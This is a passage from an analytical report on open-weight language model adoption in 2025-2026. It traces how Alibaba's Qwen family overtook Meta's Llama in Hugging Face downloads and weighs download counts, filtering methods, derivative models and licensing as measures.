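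Behemoth attracted more attention. Meta trained Maverick partly to imitate Behemoth's output and said that Behemoth, while still in training, beat GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on several mathematics and science tests. In May, *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially. Its expected release had slipped to June and then to the autumn or later, though Meta had never publicly committed to a date. According to Lockwood's *Llama 4*, Meta eventually abandoned the model because it performed poorly.

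Behemoth's failure damaged Meta's reputation but probably had little effect on Llama's downloads. Even at half a byte per parameter, its two trillion parameters would take up about 1,000 gigabytes, more than the GPU memory of a server with eight H100s. The lack of an 8B model mattered much more. Zuckerberg knew people wanted that size, and he said Meta had at least begun to make one.

### Qwen3

Alibaba released Qwen3 on 29 April, just before Meta held LlamaCon, its first conference for Llama developers. The release consisted of six dense models, with 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B parameters, and two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B (30 billion parameters in total, 3 billion active) and Qwen3-235B-A22B (235 billion in total, 22 billion active). Alibaba licensed all eight under Apache 2.0, dropping the special conditions it had attached to two sizes of Qwen2.5.

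Qwen3's main novelty was combining two modes in one model. In thinking mode, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in non-thinking mode it answers at once. Developers had previously needed a separate model for each. With Qwen3, developers could switch modes by changing a setting, and users could do so by typing "/think" or "/no_think" in a message, according to the Qwen team's launch post.

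Users could also limit the length of the reasoning. When the model reached the limit, the software inserted an instruction to answer from its reasoning so far. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the models learned to handle this interruption as a by-product of learning both modes, without being trained for it.

Thinking mode raised the 235B model's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, from 40.1 to 85.7. Maverick, which had no thinking mode, scored 38.5.

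Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as Qwen2.5, and raised the number of languages from 29 to 119. Some of this text came from its older models. Qwen2.5-VL extracted text from many PDF documents, Qwen2.5 cleaned it up, and the mathematics and programming models generated textbooks, exercises and code. Alibaba first trained Qwen3 on over 30 trillion tokens of general text, then on about 5 trillion tokens with more science, code and reasoning, and then, in a shorter stage, on long documents.

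Alibaba then distilled its two strongest models, the 32B and the 235B, into the other six. For each small model, this took about a tenth of the computing time of the full training procedure and gave better results. A company that has a good large model can therefore add small ones with little extra computing. Meta also had a large teacher model, so it is harder to explain by cost why there was no small Llama 4.

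In Alibaba's own tests, the base version of the 235B model beat Maverick's on 14 of 15 benchmarks. It lost by 0.01 points on the other, a test of regional knowledge in many languages. The Qwen team also claimed that its 32B base model beat Scout on all 15, but the team's own table shows Scout slightly ahead on that same test. The finished models were closer. With thinking off, the 235B model lost to Maverick on 8 of 23 tests, including general knowledge, graduate-level science and following instructions.

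Few people who wanted a small model would have consulted those comparisons. Their alternative was a Llama from 2024. Alibaba tested the base versions of its small models against the original Llama 3 8B. (Base models score lower than the Instruct versions that companies usually advertise.)

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.6 | 73.0 | 76.9 |
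| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 55.3 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.5 | 54.1 | 60.8 |
| Programming (EvalPlus) | 44.1 | 63.5 | 67.7 |
| Mathematics in several languages (MGSM) | 38.9 | 67.7 | 76.0 |

The 4B model beat a Llama twice its size in every row of the table. Epoch AI's capabilities index is independent evidence that the small models are strong. It rates Qwen3-8B level with Maverick, at 132, although Maverick has fifty times as many parameters. The index draws on many mathematics and reasoning tests, so it probably favours a model that can think before answering.

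In Interconnects' *Qwen 3* (2025), Lambert wrote that the models seemed less robust in everyday use than their scores suggested. He suspected that distillation had made the small ones better at benchmarks than at less familiar work. Alibaba had withheld the base versions of the 32B and 235B models, which researchers wanted for their own training experiments. Unlike Llama 4, Qwen3 also couldn't read images. Still, Lambert concluded that Qwen had become the default and had "resoundingly dethroned Llama" for the first time.

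### Who could run them

Scout's 109 billion parameters take up 218 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each and 54.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each.

| Model | Memory at 16 bits | Runs on | Memory at 4 bits | Runs on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout (109B) | 218 GB | Three H100s | 54.5 GB | One H100, or a desktop computer with about 96 GB |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 GB | A 24 GB gaming card | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
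| Qwen3-4B | 8 GB | A 12 GB gaming card | 2 GB | A recent phone |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.2 GB | A recent phone | 0.3 GB | Almost any computer or phone |

These figures cover only the parameters. The text the model is processing also takes up memory, and longer inputs take up more, so the machines in the table have more memory than the parameters need.

Scout's 17 billion active parameters make it faster but don't reduce the memory it needs. An expensive desktop with enough memory could run the 4-bit version reasonably fast, but a student with a laptop couldn't run any Llama 4 model. In *Qwen 3 offers a case study*, Willison (2025) wrote that Qwen3 covered every size he generally cared about, from models for an iPhone to a 32B model that left room for other programs on his 64-gigabyte Mac.

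Fine-tuning usually takes more memory than running a model, because the computer must also store the changes it is calculating. University groups and hobbyists who wanted to adapt a Llama model in May 2025 therefore mostly had to choose an older one.

### The summer updates

Between 21 July and 6 August, Alibaba revised three of the eight Qwen3 sizes and added "2507", for July 2025, to their names. It also dropped the switch between thinking and non-thinking modes, which it had presented three months earlier as Qwen3's main innovation. The Qwen team said it did this because of users' comments and further research. It split each revised model into an Instruct version without the thinking mode and a Thinking version that always uses it.

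| Date in 2025 | Release |
|---|---|
| 21 July | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 |
| 25 July | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 |
| 30 July | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 |
| 31 July | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 |
| 6 August | Qwen3-4B in Instruct and Thinking versions |

The new models accepted 256,000 tokens at once. On 8 August the Qwen team published instructions for raising that limit to a million in the two larger sizes.

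In July, Alibaba also released Qwen3-Coder, a 480B model for programming, including tasks in which the model uses tools and carries out many steps by itself. According to *Qwen3’s Agentic Advance*, another Chinese company, Moonshot, had taken the lead among open-weight models in such tasks with Kimi K2 less than two weeks earlier. Qwen3-Coder needs 240 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits per parameter, so it did more for Alibaba's standing with professional programmers than for its download count.

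Chinese companies were also seeking attention abroad. Lambert and Brand (2025) reported in *Latest open artifacts (#12)* that three leading Chinese laboratories had messaged Lambert in the previous couple of months to ask him to collaborate or promote their work, and that no Western company had done so.

### Meta changes course

When Meta released Llama 4, it repeated that openness was good for developers, for Meta and for the world. That summer, it became more guarded about openness. According to LeCun, Zuckerberg was "really upset" about the Llama 4 release and lost confidence in everyone involved. Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs, a new research unit named after the idea of AI that far surpasses people, under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. Meta also spent billions of dollars on staff and equipment.

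On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter about the unit's aims, *Personal Superintelligence*. He still wanted to share the benefits widely, but he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not announce that Meta would close future models, and the existing Llama models stayed available. But developers who wanted a model family to build on for several years could no longer assume that Meta would keep releasing open models.

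The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, a year and three days after Llama 4 (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). In August 2026, Meta's *Llama 4* product page still presented that generation as the latest Llama.

The letter can't explain why Qwen caught up in downloads. It came only about a month before Qwen overtook Llama, and Qwen had been gaining since at least the end of March. That was before Llama 4's release too, so the model's poor reception can't explain why Qwen began to catch up, only why Meta failed to stop it.

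### Why developers switched

The most common explanations for Qwen's faster growth are better models, a wider range of sizes, a more permissive licence and more frequent releases. Alibaba improved on all four at about the same time, so total downloads for each model family don't show how much each one contributed. Comparing downloads of individual models gives at least a rough estimate.

Small model size is the best-supported explanation for Qwen's downloads. The original Qwen3 models had the same developer, licence and release date, and the large ones were better, but people downloaded the small ones far more. By May 2026 the 0.6B had 108 million lifetime downloads, the 8B had 63 million and the 4B had 46.3 million, while the 235B had 4.4 million. If people had mainly wanted quality, the 235B would have been the most popular. DeepSeek's 671B R1 also had fewer downloads than these small models,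 at 24.8 million, although it was far more capable than any small Qwen and had an equally permissive licence.

Lambert and Brand warn that automated tests inflate the downloads of small models in particular, so these counts overstate how many people wanted small models. Some of the 0.6B's lead must come from programs that needed any small model with the Qwen3 design. The range of sizes therefore explains the download ranking better than real use.

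Google's Gemma 3, released in March 2025, also came in a wide range of sizes, from 1B to 27B, but its downloads stagnated relative to Qwen's. Differences in quality between models of similar size were probably part of the reason. In Alibaba's tests, the base version of Gemma 3 4B scored 26.1 on the MATH benchmark and Qwen3 4B scored 54.1.

Llama 4's quality or reputation also hurt it among those who could run it. Neither Scout nor Maverick appears in the May 2026 lists of the ten most downloaded models in their size classes, although tenth place required only about 3.5 million downloads in Scout's class and 3.8 million in Maverick's. Llama 3.1 405B, which is as large as Maverick and more expensive to run, had 20.6 million. Its eight-month head start hardly explains a gap of more than five to one. Llama also lost its share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to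 hosted models.

Licensing is a weaker explanation for Qwen's lead than its popularity suggests. Alibaba and Meta each released a 3B model in September 2024. Alibaba restricted its model to research, while Meta let almost any company use its model commercially. By May 2026, the Instruct version of Alibaba's model had 89.4 million downloads and the Instruct version of Meta's had 42 million. Meta's access form may have reduced Llama's downloads. A business that avoids Llama on legal advice might account for only one missing download but many missing users, so licences could matter a good deal commercially without noticeably affecting download counts.

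Lambert stressed release frequency, writing that "the soul of the Llama series died by not releasing enough models frequently enough". Qwen's summer updates came too late to have contributed much by the end of August. Even Qwen3.5-4B, a successful launch in the larger market of February 2026, had only 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The two 4B models released on 6 August 2025 could have helped Qwen pass Llama in downloads slightly sooner, but they weren't the reason it did.

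The frequency of releases mattered more over a whole year. Meta's newest small text models dated from September 2024, and its 8B from July 2024. Alibaba had replaced its models at every size up to 32B by the end of April 2025. An old model can stay popular, as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did, because existing programs keep loading it. But people starting a new project usually look for the best recent model their machine can run, and after April that was much more likely to be a Qwen model.

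Some companies still refused to switch. In *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, Willison quotes Lambert's warning that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies can't use Qwen or DeepSeek because the models are Chinese. A company that runs Qwen on its own machines keeps its data from reaching Alibaba, but the model could still write code with hidden flaws, and outsiders can't check for them conclusively without the training data. A small, up-to-date Llama would have found ready users among these companies.

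## August to October 2025: Qwen passes Llama

In the ATOM series, Qwen's total downloads first exceeded Llama's in September 2025. Lambert and Brand report 325.4 million for Qwen and 323.7 million for Llama, a lead of about 0.5%.

Six months earlier, Qwen had been far behind Llama. At the start of March, all the Chinese models in the series had 97 million downloads combined, so Qwen had at most that many. By September, its total had more than tripled, with a gain of at least 228 million. Llama gained at least 146 million over the same months but lost the lead.

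The lead then grew quickly. A Bloomberg column from November 2025, republished as ThePrint's *How much of Silicon Valley is built on Chinese AI?*, gives the ATOM totals for October and, for contrast, early 2024:

| Point in the series | Qwen | Llama | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 0.5M | 10.6M | Llama by 10.1M |
| September 2025 | 325.4M | 323.7M | Qwen by 1.7M |
| October 2025 | 385.3M | 346.2M | Qwen by 39.1M |

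From September to October, Qwen added 59.9 million downloads and Llama 22.5 million. Since March, Qwen had averaged at least 38 million a month and Llama at least 24 million. The gap opened mainly because Qwen's downloads sped up, though Llama's may also have slowed a little. The monthly figures are approximate because the September totals come from the May 2026 edition of the series and the October totals from an earlier one.

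### August, September or October?

Most accounts say Qwen passed Llama in September 2025. The ATOM Project gives that month on its website, above a chart called "Catching the Llama". Meinhardt and colleagues repeated the date and reprinted the chart in December, and The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* took the date from them. These accounts all rest on the same data series, so they don't independently confirm the date.

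However, the chart's September point covers downloads only up to 31 August. Lambert and Brand read their chart this way when they compare countries. China is ahead at the August point, and they date that change to late July. By the same reading, Qwen passed Llama in late August.

The size of Qwen's lead suggests that it drew level with Llama in late August. If Qwen was already gaining at its September rate of about 1.25 million downloads a day, it drew level on 30 August. Judging by the Chinese and American totals, its average gain from March to August was probably closer to 0.4 million a day, which would put the date at about 28 August.

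An October date for the overtaking probably comes from the news coverage. The Bloomberg column, for instance, gives Qwen's lead as of October but not when it began, so a reader could easily assume that Qwen passed Llama that month.

### The first reports

In its founding essay, published on 4 August 2025, the ATOM Project reported that Llama 3 was still about 20 million downloads ahead of Qwen2.5, with both above 120 million. It predicted that Chinese models as a whole would soon overtake American ones.

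At the end of September, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing AI models, published its own download chart. OpenAI came first, though its new open-weight models were too recent to account for so many downloads. Lambert and Brand (2025) explained in *Latest open artifacts (#15)* that CAISI had included GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that programs still request constantly. The ATOM series leaves out models that old, so Qwen's lead is only among language models released since ChatGPT. A chart of everything on the Hub could have a different company on top.

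The Washington Post brought the subject to a general audience on 13 October. According to remio, the newspaper reported that China had overtaken the United States in what it called a "key part of the AI race". The newspaper was comparing the two countries, and China had taken the lead about a month before Qwen passed Llama.

Three days later, Interconnects posted a recording of Lambert's talk at The Curve, an AI conference. The description of Interconnects' *The State of Open Models* (2025) lists "Llama's fade, Qwen's dominance" among the year's main developments. The article that discussed CAISI's chart followed on 18 October, subtitled "It's Qwen's world and we get to live in it".

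These appear to be the earliest dated statements that Qwen had passed Llama, about six weeks after their download totals met. Lambert had already called Llama dethroned in April, when Qwen3 came out, but he was judging which models developers should choose. Llama still had far more total downloads at the time.

### How far the date could move

Qwen's lead of 1.7 million on 1 September is small compared with the known errors in the data. In their October article, Lambert and Brand mention that Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the most downloaded models of all time, has bursts of 10 million or more downloads that look nothing like its normal traffic. A burst of 10 million is about six times Qwen's lead.

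The filter that removes such bursts uses the interquartile range of each model's daily downloads, which is the width of the band that holds the middle half of the days. It discards days that lie more than 2.5 times that width outside the band. If a model gets between 100,000 and 200,000 downloads on the middle half of its days, the width is 100,000, so under the usual form of this rule, any day above 450,000 is an outlier.

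Lambert and Brand had stopped using the filter by August 2025, though their description is unclear about the last three weeks of July. There is no sign of a burst in August, but the published totals can't rule one out.

The series may be missing Llama downloads from before November 2023. If so, it probably omits around 10 million, judging by Llama's total of 10.6 million in early 2024.

The table shows how far errors of this size would move the date. It assumes that Qwen gained 1.25 million downloads a day on Llama in September and between 0.4 and 1.25 million a day in August.

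| Change to the published totals | Position on 1 September | Qwen draws level |
|---|---|---|
| None | Qwen ahead by 1.7M | 28 to 30 August |
| 10M fewer for Qwen | Llama ahead by 8.3M | About 7 September |
| 10M fewer for Qwen and 10M more for Llama | Llama ahead by 18.3M | About 15 September |
| 10M fewer for Llama | Qwen ahead by 11.7M | Between 5 and 22 August |

The October totals in the Bloomberg column may date from the end of the month instead of the beginning. If so, Qwen was gaining at half the rate assumed for September, and the dates in the second and third rows move to mid-September and the end of September.

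Lambert and Brand also changed which models they counted. In October 2025 they left out quantised versions, but by May 2026 their lists included at least some that the developers had published themselves, such as a compressed Qwen3-235B. In October they had also described the outlier filter without mentioning a cut-off, so that autumn's chart may have filtered August as well. Both editions show Qwen passing Llama at the September point, which is some evidence that the date doesn't depend on any one of these choices.

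None of this casts doubt on whether Qwen passed Llama. Llama would still have been ahead at the October point only if errors had inflated Qwen's lead by more than 39 million downloads. By December, even an error of that size would not have been enough, because Qwen had 87.5 million downloads in that month alone, compared with 61.3 million for Meta and seven other developers combined. The evidence places the change of leader in late August or September 2025, but no more precisely than that.

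### Which Qwen models people downloaded

Lambert and Brand don't divide the 325.4 million among Qwen's releases. The nearest substitute is an appendix to their report that lists the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes, with lifetime counts from 23 May 2026. Of the 70 models, 27 are Qwen's. Added up by release, they give the following totals:

| Release | Models listed | Downloads by 23 May 2026 |
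|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 1 | 30.2M |
| Qwen2.5 text models, 0.5B to 7B | 6 | 476.1M |
| Qwen2.5 text models, 14B to 72B | 3 | 66.5M |
| Qwen2.5-VL (images and text) | 3 | 150.7M |
| Qwen3, original models of April 2025 | 7 | 312.3M |
| Qwen3, updates of July and August 2025 | 2 | 48.0M |
| Models released after the crossing | 5 | 233.4M |

The last row should be excluded before comparing the two generations. Most of its downloads are of Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a small model for images and text that Alibaba released in October 2025. That model had 206.8 million downloads by May 2026, more than any other in the appendix, but it contributed nothing to Qwen overtaking Llama. Counting it and its relatives would raise Qwen3's total from 360 million to 590 million and make the two generations look almost equally important.

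Among the models that existed when Qwen passed Llama, Qwen2.5 accounts for 64% of the listed downloads and Qwen3 for 33%. Nine tenths of the Qwen2.5 downloads went to models of 7B or smaller. The 1.5B-Instruct has the most, with 175 million, followed by the 7B-Instruct with 133.8 million. The bursts of 10 million downloads were also at the 1.5B size, so some of its total must be automated traffic.

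These shares reflect May 2026 better than August 2025. The 22 older models had 1,084 million downloads by May, more than three times Qwen's total when it passed Llama, so at least two thirds of the downloads in the table came later. Qwen3 gained the most from the extra time. It was four months old when Qwen passed Llama, while the main Qwen2.5 models had been out for more than eleven months.

One way to correct for this is to assume that people downloaded each model at a steady rate from its release until May 2026. On that assumption, Qwen2.5 accounted for about three quarters of the listed downloads by the end of August 2025, and Qwen3 for about a fifth. But a steady rate would also mean nearly 500 million downloads by then, about 50% more than the series shows, so downloads must have been slower at first. The shares may still be about right if downloads of both generations sped up together.

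A fifth of 325.4 million is about 65 million. The ATOM Project's August essay implies a similar figure. It compares the families one generation at a time. Llama 2 had 60 million downloads to Qwen1.5's 10 million, and Llama 3 led Qwen2.5 by 20 million, so Llama was about 70 million ahead across the two pairs. Qwen had to make up that difference with models outside the comparison, chiefly Qwen3, or with a surge of Qwen2.5 downloads in August.

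Qwen3 affected when Qwen passed Llama more than it affected Qwen's total downloads. Assuming the same steady rates, it accounted for about two fifths of Qwen's new downloads after April. Qwen2.5 had already brought Qwen close to Llama, and Qwen3 helped close the remaining gap sooner. If Alibaba had not released Qwen3 in April, Llama would probably still have led at the start of September, unless everyone who chose Qwen3 had downloaded a Qwen2.5 model instead.

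Some press reports credited Qwen3 alone with overtaking Llama. *Alibaba's Qwen3 surpasses Llama as top open-source model* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that Qwen3 had over 600 million downloads as of December 2025. That figure is hard to believe, because all the Qwen3 models listed in the appendix, including those released after Qwen passed Llama, had only 590 million downloads combined by May 2026. The 600 million was most likely the total for all generations of Qwen.

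The list includes only the top ten models in each size class. A model needed 39.4 million downloads to appear in the 1B to 5B class and 30.2 million in the 7B to 9B class, but only 3.4 million in the 50B to 100B class. The list therefore misses far more downloads of small models than of large ones. This probably undercounts Qwen more than Llama, because Alibaba publishes more versions of each small size.

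The appendix counts also seem to be calculated differently from those in the series. The sixteen Llama models in the appendix total 536.7 million downloads, compared with 476.0 million for the whole Llama family in the series in March 2026. Eleven or twelve weeks of further downloads could explain the difference, but only if the Llama models outside the top tens had very few downloads. The appendix probably uses raw lifetime counts, including the bursts.

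### Llama's older models

Llama's downloads were more concentrated, and nearly all of them went to models from 2024 or earlier.

| Release | Models listed | Downloads by 23 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | 3 | 51.6M |
| Llama 3 (April 2024) | 4 | 93.8M |
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | 4 | 198.5M |
| Llama 3.2 (September 2024) | 4 | 180.9M |
| Llama 3.3 (December 2024) | 1 | 11.9M |
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | 0 | None listed |

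Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct accounts for 28% of the listed Llama downloads. The 1B and 3B models of Llama 3.2 account for another 30%, with 68.6 million downloads for the 1B-Instruct, 52.4 million for the base 1B and 42 million for the 3B-Instruct. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the most popular Qwen model when Qwen passed Llama, accounts for only 16% of the listed downloads of older Qwen models.

Llama models were still by far the most downloaded Western models at the end of 2025, as Interconnects noted, although Meta had stopped updating them. Alibaba offered two generations of small models at once, and people kept downloading Qwen2.5 after Qwen3 came out.

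Small models, with 8B parameters or fewer, account for 80% of the listed Llama downloads and 88% of those listed for older Qwen models. Automated tests tend to use small models, so they must have inflated both totals. They could have put Qwen ahead only if they used its small models more than Meta's.

They may have done so at the very smallest sizes. Four of the ten most downloaded models under 1B are Qwen's, with 185.9 million downloads between them. Meta, which never tried to match these models, has none on that list. Assuming a steady download rate, these models supplied about 50 million of Qwen's downloads by the end of August 2025. Without them, Llama would have kept its lead for roughly two more months. But leaving them all out would be too strict, because many people run such models for real work, for example on phones.

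### AI World's higher count

The website AI World published much larger numbers in December 2025. *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* (Praas, Balland and Ríos, 2025) reported more than 750 million downloads that year for the small Qwen2.5 models and more than 500 million for Llama 3.1 and 3.2. Each figure is well above the ATOM series' October total for that whole model family.

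Two more months of downloads can't account for this. The small Qwen2.5 models in Lambert and Brand's appendix, including those that process images, had 620.7 million downloads from their release to May 2026, and the listed Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models had 379.4 million. AI World counted more downloads in part of that period than the appendix shows for all of it.

Praas and colleagues point out that their data include repeated downloads by the same user. Some people download a model again each time they need it, and others do so to inflate its count. Repeats make the figures a poor guide to the number of users, but they don't explain the discrepancy, because the Hub's public counts, on which the ATOM series is based, include them too. The outlier filter removes some repeats from the series, though apparently not from the appendix.

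The most likely explanation is that AI World counted more models. Its figures come from the data behind *Economies of Open Intelligence*, by Longpre and colleagues, and those data cover far more of the Hub. Few of the base, quantised, programming and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5 reached a top ten, but together they could add many downloads. The figures may also include copies and fine-tuned versions that other people uploaded, since *Economies of Open Intelligence* credits those to the original developer in some analyses. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports 2.7 billion downloads for Chinese developers in the same data, more than the ATOM series had for all countries together by March 2026.

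Praas and colleagues give the range of Qwen2.5 sizes as 0.6B to 7B, which adds some doubt because the smallest Qwen2.5 has 0.5B parameters and 0.6B is a Qwen3 size. Even if they included Qwen3-0.6B by mistake, its 108 million lifetime downloads would not raise the appendix total to 750 million.

AI World also counted each model's downloads for only one year after its release. That year ended in July 2025 for Llama 3.1 and in September for most Qwen2.5 models. The comparison therefore leaves out about two months in which people were still downloading Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct heavily, which somewhat overstates Qwen's advantage. By AI World's count, the small Qwen2.5 models had about 1.5 times as many downloads as Llama 3.1 and 3.2. The ratio is 1.6 in the appendix, which has no such cut-off.

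## Whether other measures show the same shift

The ATOM series adds up all downloads, whether a person or an automated system requested them. Three other records cover the same period: download logs with each user counted once a day, the derivative models that people upload to the Hub, and traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Qwen is ahead of Llama in all three in 2025, but behind DeepSeek in two of them.

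### What distorts the raw counts

vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, is a well-documented source of automated requests. Its tests kept downloading OPT-125M, a small Meta model from 2022, although hardly anyone still used it, as Longpre and colleagues point out. OPT isn't part of the Llama family and is older than ChatGPT, so the ATOM series leaves these requests out.

Qwen now benefits from a similar habit, and its requests do count. The vLLM documentation gives Qwen3-0.6B as the default model, which the program loads if the user doesn't name one. Anyone who installs vLLM and starts it once to test it can therefore add to Qwen's total. This default helped Qwen pass Llama if vLLM adopted it before September 2025, and otherwise only widened the lead. Either way the effect is limited, because Qwen3-0.6B accounts for only about a twelfth of the Qwen downloads that Lambert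 and Brand list by model.

Heavy commercial use distorts the counts in the opposite direction, since a cloud company may download a model only once. A reader of Interconnects objected that one such download of Kimi K2, a very large Chinese model, could represent far more use than thousands of hobbyists trying Qwen's 8B model on their laptops. The large American clouds all offer Llama, so Hub downloads probably miss much of its business use.

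Developers in China can also get models from ModelScope, a site Alibaba runs that is much like the Hub. The ATOM series doesn't cover ModelScope, which presumably understates Qwen's downloads more than Llama's. Lambert suggested that comparing the two sites might give a rough idea of where demand comes from, since Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads by country.

The download counters sometimes go wrong. In *Report*, the Hugging Face user llama-anon asked whether a fault explained one model's 758 million downloads in a month, more than twice what all Qwen models had accumulated when they passed Llama. A reply in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* lists earlier faults, including one in June 2025, about three months before Qwen took the lead, that affected updates to both the 30-day and the all-time counts. A late update moves downloads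 from one month to the next, but the running total is correct again once the counter catches up.

The falls in June 2026 were more worrying, because they removed downloads that the Hub had already counted. Qwen3.5-4B lost 8.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 10.4% in the same five days. Hugging Face's staff acknowledged the problem but gave no cause. It could have been a bug or a late attempt to remove automated traffic. Qwen's lead on 1 September 2025 was 0.5%, so a correction of this size to only one family could change the date when Qwen overtook Llama, but it couldn't erase the lead of nearly two to one that Qwen had by March 2026.

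### One download per user per day

Longpre and colleagues avoided much of this distortion by counting at most one download of each model per user per day. They also excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 of the 1.88 million models on the Hub. Those models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads, and the final count was 2.2 billion downloads.

To exclude requests from outdated software, Longpre and colleagues count a download in their main comparisons only if the model was less than a year old at the time. They reason that a better or cheaper model has usually appeared by then. In a 2026 revision, they repeated the analysis with a six-month limit and with no limit. The trends were similar with the six-month limit, but with no limit, old text and image analysis models such as BERT took up much of the chart.

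For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the leading uploaders had these shares of downloads:

| Uploader | Share | What it uploads |
|---|---|---|
| lmstudio-community | 16.4% | Other developers' models, repackaged for the desktop program LM Studio |
| DeepSeek | 9.6% | Its own models |
| Comfy | 5.4% | Image and video models, repackaged for the program ComfyUI |
| Qwen | 4.6% | Its own models |
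| mlx-community | 2.6% | Other developers' models, repackaged for Apple computers |
| Tenth place | 2.2% | |
| Meta's Llama | Under 2.2% | Its own models |

DeepSeek has twice Qwen's share here but is far behind it in the ATOM series. The once-a-day rule is probably one reason. Qwen's most popular models are small, so they attract many repeated requests from test servers, which the rule removes. DeepSeek's downloads depended less on such repetition, because the publicity around R1 in January 2025 made many different people want to try it, and the rule still counts each of them.

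AI World's figures, which come from the same project and include repeated downloads, support this explanation. They rank Qwen first, DeepSeek second and Llama third among recent models in 2025. But the two rankings cover different months and may credit repackaged copies differently, so repeated downloads may not explain the whole reversal.

DeepSeek also gets credit for models it built on Qwen. Three of its own designs, R1, V3 and the image model Janus-Pro-7B, together had 4.6% of downloads, the same share as the entire Qwen account. The other five points of DeepSeek's share include the distillations of R1, four of which are fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models. If half of those five points came from the Qwen distillations, crediting that half to Alibaba would put both companies at 7.1%.

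In some analyses, Longpre and colleagues do assign credit in that way. They follow the recorded links from a derivative model back through its base models until they reach one with no known parent, and they credit the download to that model's developer. If the uploader recorded no parent, the uploader keeps the credit. Their chart for this method doesn't show Qwen and Llama separately, so we can't tell from it which gains more.

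The three repackagers in the table account for more than a fifth of all downloads, and they repackage models from both families. Copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct in a format for phones and web browsers are among the ten most downloaded recent models, with 1.0% and 0.9% of downloads respectively. Neither copy counts towards the original developer's share. Meta's whole account had at most a little over twice as many downloads as that one Llama copy.

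The table's start date puts Llama at a further disadvantage. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, just too early to be included, while Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September, so the main Qwen2.5 models are all eligible. The charts of shares over time count Llama 3.1, but only until July 2025, the same cut-off that lowered its total in AI World's figures.

Counting the missing model, Llama 3.1, probably wouldn't put Llama ahead of Qwen. In Lambert and Brand's lists, Llama 3.1 has about as many lifetime downloads as all later Llama models combined. Doubling Meta's 2.2% share to include it gives at most about 4.5%, slightly below Qwen's 4.6%, and Meta's real share before doubling may be well under 2.2%. But the table alone is weaker evidence for Qwen's lead than it looks.

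### China, the United States and uploaders without a country

In the same data, China has 17.1% of downloads and the United States 15.8%, the first time China had been ahead. Llama 3.1 matters more in this comparison, because counting it could add a little over two points to the American share, enough to put the United States back in front. Older Chinese models would also add to China's share, though probably by less.

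More than half of the downloads aren't assigned to any country. Individuals account for 33.8% and international or online groups for 23.8%. Longpre and colleagues assign organisations to the country of their headquarters and, for privacy, don't guess where individual users live. If an online group repackages a Chinese or American model, downloads of that version don't count towards the original developer's country. Longpre and colleagues warn against treating national shares as a measure of geopolitical strength.

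In its spring 2026 review, Hugging Face put China's share over the past year at 41%, the largest of any country. The review covers later months, when Chinese models were more popular, but that can hardly explain the whole difference from 17.1%. Hugging Face may also have left out uploaders without a country. Leaving them out of Longpre and colleagues' figures raises China's share to 40% and the United States' to 37%. Hugging Face also found China ahead in both monthly and overall downloads.

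### Models built on Qwen and Llama

Test servers inflate counts of derivative models much less than download counts, because publishing a derivative takes more effort than downloading a model. Lambert and Brand identify derivatives by a tag in which the uploader names the base model. They count only those with more than five downloads and leave out copies in formats such as GGUF, since these usually repackage a model without changing what it does.

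Llama's share of new derivatives was 25% in November 2023, when most people were building on Mistral's models. It peaked at 44% in August 2024, a month after Llama 3.1 came out, and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, when Google's Gemma models had about 10%.

It is less clear when Qwen took the lead. Lambert and Brand write that it became the main choice of base model as early as June 2024, but elsewhere in the report they attribute that month's figure mostly to spam that had got past the five-download minimum. The spam explanation is more convincing, because Alibaba didn't release Qwen2.5 until September and Llama had its best month in August. From May 2025 onwards, Qwen's share was at least 40% and growing slowly, so it probably took the lead between autumn 2024 and spring 2025.

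That was before Qwen overtook Llama in downloads, as one would expect of a monthly share. It also fits the evidence that Qwen was gaining downloads faster than Llama by about the end of March 2025.

Qwen also leads in running totals of derivatives. In March 2026, Hugging Face found that Alibaba had more derivatives than Google and Meta combined. By that summer, Qwen had 4.7 times as many as Llama, according to a later Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Qwen is ahead even though these totals include the years when most developers preferred Llama.

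Counts of derivatives are also biased, because they mostly reflect what researchers and hobbyists do in public. A fine-tuned Qwen with six downloads counts as much as one with six million, and a company that adapts a model for its own product rarely uploads the result. Interconnects noted that Composer, the programming model of the American company Cursor, is a fine-tuned version of a large Chinese model. A model like that may handle more work than thousands of public derivatives, but it can't be counted unless the company publishes it.

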